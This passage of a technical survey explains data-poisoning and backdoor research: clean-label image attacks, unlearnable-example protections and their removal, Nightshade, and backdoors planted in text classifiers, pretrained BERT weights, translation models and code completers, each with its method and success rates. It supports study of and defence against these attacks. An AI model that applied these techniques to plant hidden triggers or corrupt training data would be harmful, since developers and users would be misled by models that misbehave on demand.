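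In Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning test, this method reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisoned images among 50,000, and without the faint overlay. Its poisoned images made the network move the target's features across the decision boundary, instead of colliding with the target in feature space as the earlier ones had.

The attack also worked on networks trained from scratch, which no earlier attack with correct labels had managed. With 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10 but a tenth of the images in one class, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The ResNet20 network, for example, classified the chosen birds as dogs in 72% of cases. Feature collision never succeeded in this test. The success rate fell most sharply when the share of poisoned images was reduced from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered image occasionally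 worked.

Poison made against ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time against two other network designs. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its networks and training methods from customers. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, more than 15% of attempts succeeded. Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Witches' Brew* that it would have taken more than 500 days for ImageNet.

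### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues reduced those 500 days to less than four hours. They started from the attack that correct labelling rules out, which is to insert the target with the wrong label. The network would learn the label from the gradient of its loss on that image. The attacker can instead alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. If $y_a$ is the label the attacker wants and $\Delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of $P$ poisoned images, the two gradients are

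$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(t, y_a;\theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i;\theta)$$

and the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when they point the same way. The attacker ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary a lot during training. The parameters $\theta$ come from one network already trained on clean data and stay fixed. The calculation uses only the poisoned images, so it is fast when there are few.

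We can see from this approach why the poison share matters. A training step of size $\alpha$ along an average gradient $g$ changes the attacker's loss by about $-\alpha\, g_t\cdot g$. If $s$ is the poison share and $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ are the average gradients on clean and poisoned images, the attacker's loss falls when

$$s\; g_t\cdot \bar g_p \;>\; -(1-s)\; g_t\cdot \bar g_c$$

Suppose that $g_t\cdot\bar g_p$ is 1 and $g_t\cdot\bar g_c$ is −0.01, because ordinary bird images train the network to classify the target as a bird. The attacker then needs to poison about 1% of the training set, whether it has ten thousand images or a million. Clean images hardly oppose a backdoor in this way. The required share can change during training, since both gradients shrink as the network fits the data.

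Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the training gradient stays aligned with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough. However, they create this alignment at only one set of parameters, with no guarantee that it persists at others. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it became negative after the first phase when the model was trained on clean data.

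The poison also has to work when the victim randomly crops and flips the training images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not prepared for it. Applying random crops and flips while making the poison raised the success rate to 91%. The attacker also repeated the optimisation from eight random starting points and kept the best result.

The table shows success rates from Geiping and colleagues for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. They ran the two feature-based objectives within their own procedure, so the rates for those two also benefit from the crops and restarts.

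| Attack | Small six-layer network, changes up to 32 levels | ResNet-18, changes up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

On ImageNet, the attack made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassify the target 80% of the time with 0.05% of the training data poisoned and changes of at most eight colour levels. All the poison comes from the class whose label the attacker wants. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of about 1,000 images each, or somewhat more, so one class is roughly 0.1% of the data, and 0.05% is about half of that class, or more than 600 images. Some of the other ImageNet tests used 0.1%, which is practically every image in the class.

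Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with changes of up to 32 levels, to Google's service. The attacker's label was among the service's five most likely answers in all five runs, but was the top answer in only one.

### The attacks under equal conditions

These papers used different networks, training methods and limits on visible changes, so their success rates can't be compared directly. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced earlier attacks under conditions close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per test, with random targets and classes in most of them.

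| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% |
| Standard optimiser, with normalised, cropped and flipped images | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as in the original) |
| Changes of at most 8 colour levels | 7% | 80% |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network design unknown | 4% | 16% |
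| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

The original feature-collision test used a small, dated network and set no firm limit on the changes to each pixel, so some of the images labelled as cats were unrecognisable. The convex polytope attack depended most on the training method. When that changed, its success rate fell from 88% to 12% according to the appendix of Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper, or to 19% according to the main text. The same change cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1%.

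Some of the other criticisms do less to explain the high success rates in earlier papers. Those papers often tested a single pair of classes and only 30 to 50 targets, which makes their results uncertain but not necessarily too high. Both attacks did slightly worse on the original pairs than on random pairs when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them.

If flipping the target image reduces success from 92% to 7%, the attack is mostly useful against a fixed file, such as an image the attacker will upload later. It is less useful for making a system miss a particular car, because the attacker cannot know exactly which photograph the system's camera will take.

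Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a common benchmark that allowed colour changes of at most eight levels. In the tests with a frozen feature extractor, the extractor was trained on different data than the victim's last layer. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen and known | CIFAR-10, frozen and unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen and known | TinyImageNet, frozen and unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
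|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The from-scratch figures for CIFAR-10 average over three network designs. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the design the attacker used as a surrogate, but in only 8% on VGG11. The reported rate for the same kind of network as the surrogate was 90% when the attacker could change the pixels by twice as much. Geiping and colleagues also ran the benchmark and raised the average to about 41% by using six surrogates, two of each design. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison.

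Correctly labelled poison therefore remained a threat to networks trained from scratch, but it was much less reliable than the best published figures suggested. The strongest result that survived was bullseye polytope's success in 85% to 100% of trials against a frozen feature extractor that the attacker knew. This case is realistic because many people build on public networks. When the attacker did not know the extractor, none of the attacks succeeded in more than about one trial in ten. The TinyImageNet figures of 44% and 32% come from only 25 trials each, too few to show which of the two attacks is better.

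### More clean images for the same poison

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether a fixed poison share gives a fixed success rate. They kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. In setups close to the original ones, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%. They concluded that researchers cannot compare attacks by poison percentage alone if the datasets differ in size.

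A fixed number of poisoned images did not give a fixed success rate either. A separate test kept the CIFAR-10 benchmark's training set at 2,500 images and added more poison. Together, the two sets of results show how the same number of poisoned images performs in a larger training set when the feature extractor is known and frozen.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
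|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

Both attacks became much weaker as clean images were added. When poison was held at 1% of the training set, feature collision's success rate in this benchmark stayed between 10% and 23% for all training sets of 1,000 images or more, so it followed the share of poison more closely than the number of poisoned images. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 33% with 2,500 images to 4% with 50,000, so the attack would have needed a growing share of poison to stay as effective.

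The poisoned share of the class changed as well. In a training set of 25,000 images, 250 poisoned images are a tenth of one class, but in a set of 2,500 they are the whole class. To see how much of a class an attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, someone who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of all the data. Geiping and colleagues reached 80% on ImageNet with five times that share.

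## Small changes to every training image, 2019 to 2025

The attackers described so far could alter only part of the training data. From 2019, researchers also studied someone who can change every training image slightly but keeps the correct labels. This person often owns the data. A company may want to release data for review without letting the recipients train a good model on them, and people may want to post photographs without helping a stranger build a face-recognition system. The poison share can reach 100%, but the change to each pixel is limited because the images have to look normal.

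### DeepConfuse

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator for this purpose, known as DeepConfuse. The generator $g$ has the structure of an autoencoder but outputs a noise pattern of the same size as the image. Its last layer keeps every value of the noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If $\xi$ stands for the generator's parameters and $f_\theta$ for the victim's classifier, the attacker solves

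$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),\, y\big)$$

The victim trains on images with noise, and the attacker wants the resulting classifier to have a high loss on the same images without the noise.

The attacker trains an imaginary victim and works out what a single training step does. With step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the two calculations are

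$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),\, y\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big)$$

The first is a pseudo-update. The attacker computes $\theta'$ to see how the noise would change the classifier, then discards it. The generator affects the clean loss only through $\theta'$, so its gradient contains the second derivative that was missing from the gradient of Yang and colleagues' generator in 2017.

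When Feng and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, neither converged, so they separated the two loops. The imaginary victim completes a training run while the generator stays fixed, and the attacker records the victim's parameters and images at every step. The attacker then goes through the record and adjusts the generator at each step with a pseudo-update. This cycle repeats 500 times, each time from new random parameters, much as *MetaPoison* later restarted its surrogates. A second version avoids storing the record by updating a copy of the generator during the run and replacing the original with it at the end.

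The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs. The noise limits appear to refer to pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data | Noise limit | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The ImageNet test had two classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish, so 54.2% is close to guessing. The figure is also uncertain, because there were only 100 test images and the result varied a lot between runs. The MNIST result is far below guessing, so the network must have learned to tell the digits apart but attached the wrong labels to them. But the MNIST limit of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 colour levels out of 255, which anyone can see on a black background, while the CIFAR-10 limit allows about eight.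 The damage to MNIST rose suddenly once the MNIST limit passed 0.15.

Feng and colleagues could also choose which mistakes the victim network made. When they trained the generator to make the network classify each digit as the next one up, the network did so for 79.7% of test images. The noise also worked against networks of other designs and, on MNIST, even against an SVM and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

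To find out what the victim classifiers had learned, the researchers gave them the noise for each test image without the image. They still predicted the correct label in 95.15% of cases on MNIST, 93.00% on ImageNet and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. The generator receives only the image, not its label, so it had evidently learned to recognise the class and encode it in the noise. The classifiers then learned to predict the class from that noise.

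Feng and colleagues did not regard their method, DeepConfuse, as data poisoning. In their view, poisoning research limits how many samples the attacker may change, whereas they limited the size of each change and wanted to learn about neural networks. Later papers still classify DeepConfuse as an indiscriminate poisoning attack.

### Lowering the loss and raising it

DeepConfuse needs several days of computation even for small images. Two simpler methods followed in 2021, with opposite objectives.

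Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes an image as easy as possible to classify. Their reasoning was that a network learns from its errors, so an image with almost no loss teaches it nothing. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)}\; \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The owner trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise $\delta$ on each image to lower that network's loss, and repeats both steps until the network makes hardly any errors. The noise can differ between images or be the same for all images of a class.

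A ResNet-18 network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached an accuracy of about 95%. Changing each pixel value in the training images by at most eight levels reduced this to 19.93% with separate noise for each image and 16.42% with one pattern per class. On 100 classes of ImageNet, one pattern per class reduced accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. Even a random pattern for each class eventually spoiled the training, but the victim could avoid this by stopping early, before the network came to rely on the pattern.

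Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, do the reverse. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes an already trained network misclassify it, and normally serves for evasion. Fowl and colleagues used such images as training data, with their original labels. They train one network on clean data, freeze its parameters $\theta^*$ and solve

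$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In a second version, they choose one wrong class for each true class and move all the true class's images towards it. Neither version requires predicting how the victim will train a model, and the owner can alter each new image separately, which would suit a social-media company that constantly receives pictures.

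A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with the first version and to 1.45% with the second. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the first version moves the images towards only a few of the 1,000 classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the victim model does not use them.

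Huang and colleagues had also tried adding noise chosen separately for each image to raise the network's loss, but the network still learned normally. They used 20 optimisation steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for the victim's random crops and flips. These differences may explain the conflicting results.

### Why both work

Noise that raises the loss adds features of a wrong class. For example, a dog image may gain features that networks associate with cats but keep the label "dog". A network trained on such images learns to associate those features with "dog", then classifies clean cat images as dogs. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this by relabeling each altered image with the class predicted by the network used to make the noise. Training on the new labels raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, which shows that the altered images contain plenty of useful information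 that doesn't match their original labels.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues compare the two directions in a simple model with two classes. Each image has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average +0.01 and −0.01. Within each class, every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier classifies about 92% of images correctly.

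Suppose the attacker can move each feature by 0.02. If the attacker reverses the weak features in the training data, they point to the wrong class, and the best classifier for those data correctly labels only 50% of clean images, or 9% when there are 40,000 weak features. If the attacker instead strengthens the weak features to ±0.03, the classifier relies on them too much, but with 10,000 of them it still correctly labels about 90% of clean images.

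This model accounts for noise that raises the loss, but it doesn't explain why noise that lowers the loss reduced a real network's accuracy to below 20%. In the model, the attacker only strengthens features that clean images also have, while real noise can add patterns that clean images lack.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found such patterns in every type of noise they examined. They trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the noise alone. The table shows how well it fitted, and how accurately a ResNet-18 trained on images with the noise classified clean CIFAR-10 images. The last column comes from Fowl and colleagues, except for the final row.

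| Training images | Linear classifier's fit to the noise | ResNet-18 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.9% (fitted to the images) | 94.56% |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 31.10% |
| Noise that lowers the loss | 100.0% | 19.85% |
| Noise that raises the loss | 91.5% | 6.25% |
| Noise towards a chosen wrong class | 100.0% | 7.25% |
| Synthetic noise | linear by design | 13.54% |

A linear classifier fits less than half of the clean images but nearly all of the noise. The noise is therefore a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in training and is missing or misleading afterwards. To test whether a shortcut alone is enough, Yu and colleagues made one without a network or optimisation. They picked a corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scattered random points around it, turned each point into an image of coarse square patches and added it faintly to a training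 image. The noise took less than three seconds to make, compared with nearly an hour for noise that lowers the loss, and did more damage. The patches had to be coarse because finer noise lost its effect when the victim cropped and flipped the images.

The network probably ignores the pictures for the same reason it hardly learned a trigger on correctly labelled birds it already recognised. Once one feature predicts the label, the weights on the others stop changing. Here this helps the attacker because the false feature is easier to learn.

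### When part of the data stays clean

A shortcut that relies on appearing in every image is vulnerable to clean images, because the network can classify those only by learning their real content. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with separate noise for each image, and also trained networks on the clean images alone.

| Share of images altered | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean ones only |
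|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | no clean images |

When Fowl and colleagues altered 90% of the training images, the model still reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% when trained on the 5,000 clean images alone. The 45,000 altered images contributed little but did not ruin the model. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy this way therefore has to alter almost the whole dataset, so the number of altered images needed grows with the dataset's size.

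The same result looks better for an owner who only wants to keep data out of a model, because the altered images are nearly useless to the person who took them. The protection also works for a single class if the owner can alter all of its images. When Yu and colleagues altered one class of CIFAR-10, the trained network correctly classified 2.7% of the clean test images from that class and 94.7% of those from the other classes.

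Huang and colleagues added noise to every training image of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of 10,575 people. The network recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% to 8%. The 50 people made up less than 0.5% of the dataset, so the share of each person's images that is altered matters far more here than the overall share. In practice, a company may already hold older, unaltered photographs of a person, or find others that friends have posted.

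The protection was also weaker against systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. These systems need only a good feature extractor, which they can learn from other people's faces.

### Adversarial training as a reply

In adversarial training, the victim does not train on the images as they are. At each step, the victim looks for the change within a radius $r$ that most increases the loss on each image, and trains on that version. Tao and colleagues proved that this limits the damage from any noise of size $\epsilon \le r$:

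$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

The left side is the average loss on clean data, and the right side is the average worst-case loss around the altered data. Each clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of its altered version, so it is one of the images the worst case covers, and its loss can't be higher than the worst-case loss.

The bound helps only if the network can reach a low worst-case loss, which it often can in practice. Adversarial training raised accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' altered CIFAR-10 images from about 7% to 83.01%, and Huang and colleagues report about 79% for theirs. Simpler remedies did much less for Fowl and colleagues' images. Blurring, for example, gave 11.94%. But adversarial training takes far more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 network whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with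 adversarial training.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) counters adversarial training with noise that lowers the loss even when the victim trains on the worst-case change to each image. Tao and colleagues' bound implies that a low worst-case loss on the noisy images also means a low loss on the clean versions, unless the noise is larger than the changes the victim trains against. The owner therefore has to use noise larger than those changes.

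### Nightshade and single concepts

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, so an artist can alter only a tiny part of the data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, observed that this may be enough to corrupt how a model draws one concept, such as a dog, because the attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs. In a common dataset of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions.

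Shan and colleagues first paired captions about one concept with pictures of another, such as "dog" with cats. This took 500 to 1,000 samples per concept, and a filter that compares pictures with captions could find them. Nightshade improves on it in three steps:

1. The attacker picks captions that are mainly about dogs, with little other content.
2. A text-to-image model generates typical pictures of a cat, called anchors.
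3. The attacker alters real dog pictures until their features match those of the anchors, while a measure of visible difference stays below a limit.

The last step is feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues also used in their attack on classifiers. A person sees a correctly captioned dog, but the model learns the features of a cat. The earlier steps make the poisoned samples resemble one another, so their gradients add up, whereas the gradients from ordinary pictures partly cancel because the pictures are more varied.

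Shan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a separate classifier found something other than the requested concept in the generated picture. Fifty poisoned samples gave a success rate of 70 to 80%. For the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion, 100 samples gave 85% and 200 gave 96%. With 200 samples, poison made for one model succeeded at least 72% of the time on models of other designs. The damage also spread to words related to the poisoned one, such as "puppy" for "dog", so rewording the request did not avoid it.

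In a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisoned samples Nightshade needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. If that ratio held for 600 million pictures, of which 0.1% mention dogs, the attacker would need about 12,000 samples. SDXL and the two other large models needed far fewer, although they had learned each concept from nearly a million pictures. But Shan and colleagues attacked them during an update on only 100,000 new pictures. At the same frequency, about 100 of those would mention dogs, so 100 poisoned samples would make up half of the dog pictures in the update. Nightshade therefore also depends on the share of data that is poisoned, measured within one concept's recent data.

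The same applies to their attempt to break a whole model. They poisoned 250 concepts with 100 samples each, and SDXL then produced poor pictures even for concepts they had not attacked. The 25,000 poisoned samples made up a fifth of the update.

### Removing the protection

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists, who downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. Shan and colleagues hoped to make it costly for companies to ignore requests not to use someone's work. The filters they tested found fewer than half of the poisoned pictures while discarding 10% of the clean ones. The researchers argued that even a reliable detector would help artists, because a company that removed the poisoned pictures would no longer train on them.

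This argument fails if a company can remove the noise and keep the picture. Ordinary JPEG compression disturbs some such noise. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines poison against a method that teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Most pixel changes lay near the permitted limits before compression and clustered around zero afterwards. A company can also harden the encoder that turns pictures into features. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that this kept Nightshade's success rate low.

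Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a tool that detects the noise and takes it out. Because the protection apps are public, anyone can make as many altered pictures as they like and use them as training data for a detector. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed then works. An autoencoder suppresses the content of a picture $x$ and reconstructs only the noise, $\hat\delta$. If the entropy of $\hat\delta$, a measure of how varied its values are, exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the noise:

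$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. A single model also recognised noise from several tools, including Glaze, an earlier app that protects an artist's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes this to the regular structure of the noise. The shortcuts that Yu and colleagues found in poison for classifiers had a similar weakness, since a detector can easily learn a pattern simple enough for a victim model to learn quickly. In the University of Cambridge's account of the work, Foerster warns that companies may still train on artists' pictures without their consent, even if the artists use Nightshade.

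## From images to text and web data, 2019 to 2023

Many attacks on images depend on changes too small to notice, which have no equivalent in text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can calculate which small change to an embedding would do the most harm, but the changed embedding rarely corresponds to a word, and any reader can see when one word replaces another.

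Models also increasingly learned from unlabelled web data. Instead of training a network from scratch, developers often downloaded one that someone else had pretrained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned it on a smaller dataset for their own task. Training in two stages gives attackers more places to intervene, but the victim's fine-tuning can undo an earlier attack.

### A sentence as the trigger

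Backdoor attacks needed little adaptation to work on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked an LSTM that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what came before. The attacker added a neutral sentence, the trigger, to some negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. The attacker knew nothing about the network and had only a small part of the training data.

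The clean training set had 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. The table shows how often the network classified negative reviews containing the trigger as positive, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poison and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. Because the clean network misclassified about 15% of reviews, some of the negative reviews in this test would probably have been classified as positive even without a backdoor. This matters mainly for the lowest figures in the table.

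As with triggers on images, the clean data hardly oppose the backdoor. Dai and Chen did not vary the size of the training set.

Using a generator is another way to get around the problem that words are discrete. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) changed an autoencoder's numerical representation of a text and let the autoencoder produce the words. With 1% poison, their attack on a fine-tuned version of BERT, a widely used pretrained language network, succeeded on more than 80% of inputs with the trigger.

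### What survives the victim's fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes an altered copy of BERT. The victim downloads it and fine-tunes all its parameters on clean data, whereas the customer in *BadNets* left the layers with the backdoor unchanged.

Let $L_P$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger, and $L_{FT}$ the victim's loss during fine-tuning. As with gradient matching, a training step helps the attacker if the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. If they point in opposing directions, the victim's fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore looked for parameters that minimise

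$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda\max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term penalises opposing gradients and is zero otherwise. It roughly solves a bilevel problem in which the attacker chooses the starting parameters instead of the data.

They also used rare words as triggers, because fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that does not appear in the victim's data. Before optimising, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the attacker's chosen class, such as words of praise for positive reviews.

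The table compares this method with ordinary training on poisoned data when the attacker knows the victim's fine-tuning data. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and, for the other tasks, F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Both run from 0 to 100. In the last two rows, the victim fine-tuned with steps 2.5 times as large and batches a quarter of the size.

| Task | Clean score without attack | Ordinary backdoor: success | Ordinary backdoor: clean score | Full method: success | Full method: clean score |
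|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.9 | 100% | 91.5 | 100% | 92.3 |
| Toxic language | 80.2 | 99.2% | 78.3 | 100% | 79.3 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 97.1% | 41.0 | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Sentiment, larger steps | 90.9 | 39.5% | 89.5 | 63.1% | 90.7 |
| Toxic language, larger steps | 79.3 | 56.7% | 78.3 | 100% | 78.7 |

With the usual settings, even an ordinary backdoor survived fine-tuning on sentiment and toxic language. The more elaborate method helped most when the attacker had to use a different dataset from the victim's. For example, when the attacker prepared a sentiment network with longer film reviews from another source, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 14.5% of the time and the full method 100%. Spam detection was harder to attack. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the signs of spam in these emails are too clear for a trigger to outweigh easily.

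Larger steps weakened the backdoor in sentiment classification considerably, but they lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy by two points. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning mainly removes backdoors in the higher layers, so the paper's attack plants them in the first layers.

Kurita and colleagues put triggers in half of the examples they used to train the network, so their experiments do not show how much data an outsider would need to poison.

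Another test used the names of five technology companies as triggers, so anyone who wrote about one of them would activate the backdoor without knowing it. The attack still succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean data was 92%.

### Poison that never mentions the trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted this kind of backdoor only by adding training samples. The attacker chooses a phrase that other people will write, such as a product name, and wants the model to make a particular mistake whenever the phrase appears. The simplest poisoned samples pair the phrase with a wrong label, but a victim who notices the mistakes can find those samples by searching for the phrase. Wallace and colleagues therefore made poisoned samples that share no tokens with the phrase.

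They looked one training step ahead. If $D$ is a batch of clean data, $P$ the poison, $\eta$ the step size and $e_i$ the embedding of the poison's $i$-th token, the step and its effect on the attacker's loss $L_a$ are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D\cup P,\theta), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L_a(\theta')}{\partial e_i} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial e_i}$$

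$g_i$ has the same form as the one-step gradient of 2017, with an embedding in place of a poisoned image. Here the simulated step includes clean data, and the attacker wants to lower the loss instead of raising it. Wallace and colleagues took the approach from *MetaPoison*, including its averaging over several models at different stages of training.

What the attacker does with the gradient has to differ. An image attack moves each pixel a little in the best direction. For text, the attacker scores every token in the vocabulary $V$ and looks for

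$$e_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{e\in V}\; e\cdot g_i$$

Suppose each embedding were a single number, the current token's value were 0.2, and the gradient of the attacker's loss were −2, so that a higher value would lower the loss. A pixel could be changed to 0.21, but a token has to be replaced by another token, and the nearest useful one might be at 0.9. The estimated drop in loss from that replacement is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, but such estimates are reliable only for small changes. Wallace and colleagues therefore used these estimates to shortlist tokens, then calculated the actual loss for each candidate.

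They tested the attack on three tasks. They tried to make a sentiment classifier label negative sentences containing the phrase as positive, a dialogue model write negatively about a product, and a translation model mistranslate the name of a drink.

| Task | Clean training examples | Poison that contains the phrase | Poison without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,439 | 100% with 50 samples | 49% with 50 samples, for one of the phrases |
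| Dialogue | about 50,000 | little effect below 50 samples | nearly 20% with 150 samples |
| Translation | 160,239 | 100% with more than 30 samples | over 40% with 150 samples |

The sentiment classifier's clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%. In the translation test, the poison could share one word with the phrase, and the attacker repeated some samples to reach 150.

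Concealment therefore made the attack much weaker. It was also incomplete, because the search often produced text that was not fluent English. A keyword search would miss these samples, but a person reading them might notice the odd wording.

Fifty poison samples are about 0.07% of the sentiment data. Only about 7,000 of the clean examples are whole sentences, and the rest are fragments of them, so the poison share is about 0.7% when measured against whole sentences. The share also depends on the unit of counting in the attack on SpamBayes, which used oversized messages.

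### Insecure suggestions for programmers

Programmers can also activate a backdoor by doing their normal work. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked code completers, which suggest how to continue a line of code. Their attacker wants the completer to recommend an insecure option wherever a programmer makes a particular security choice, such as selecting an encryption mode. Completers learn from popular public repositories, whose owners can add files.

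Schuster and colleagues trained one completer based on the language model GPT-2 and another based on Pythia, an LSTM design that Microsoft had used in a product. The training data came from 2,800 repositories. For each insecure option, the researchers added 800 files that used it. For some options, they also added 800 files with harmless code from the same software module.

The three options were a weak encryption mode, an outdated security protocol and too few rounds of computation to protect a password. Before poisoning, the GPT-2 completer suggested each of them first in at most 2.2% of test files. Afterwards, it did so in 100%, 90.5% and 77.4% of files respectively. Pythia was harder to attack. After poisoning, it suggested the outdated protocol first in 39.5% of files but never suggested the weak encryption mode first.

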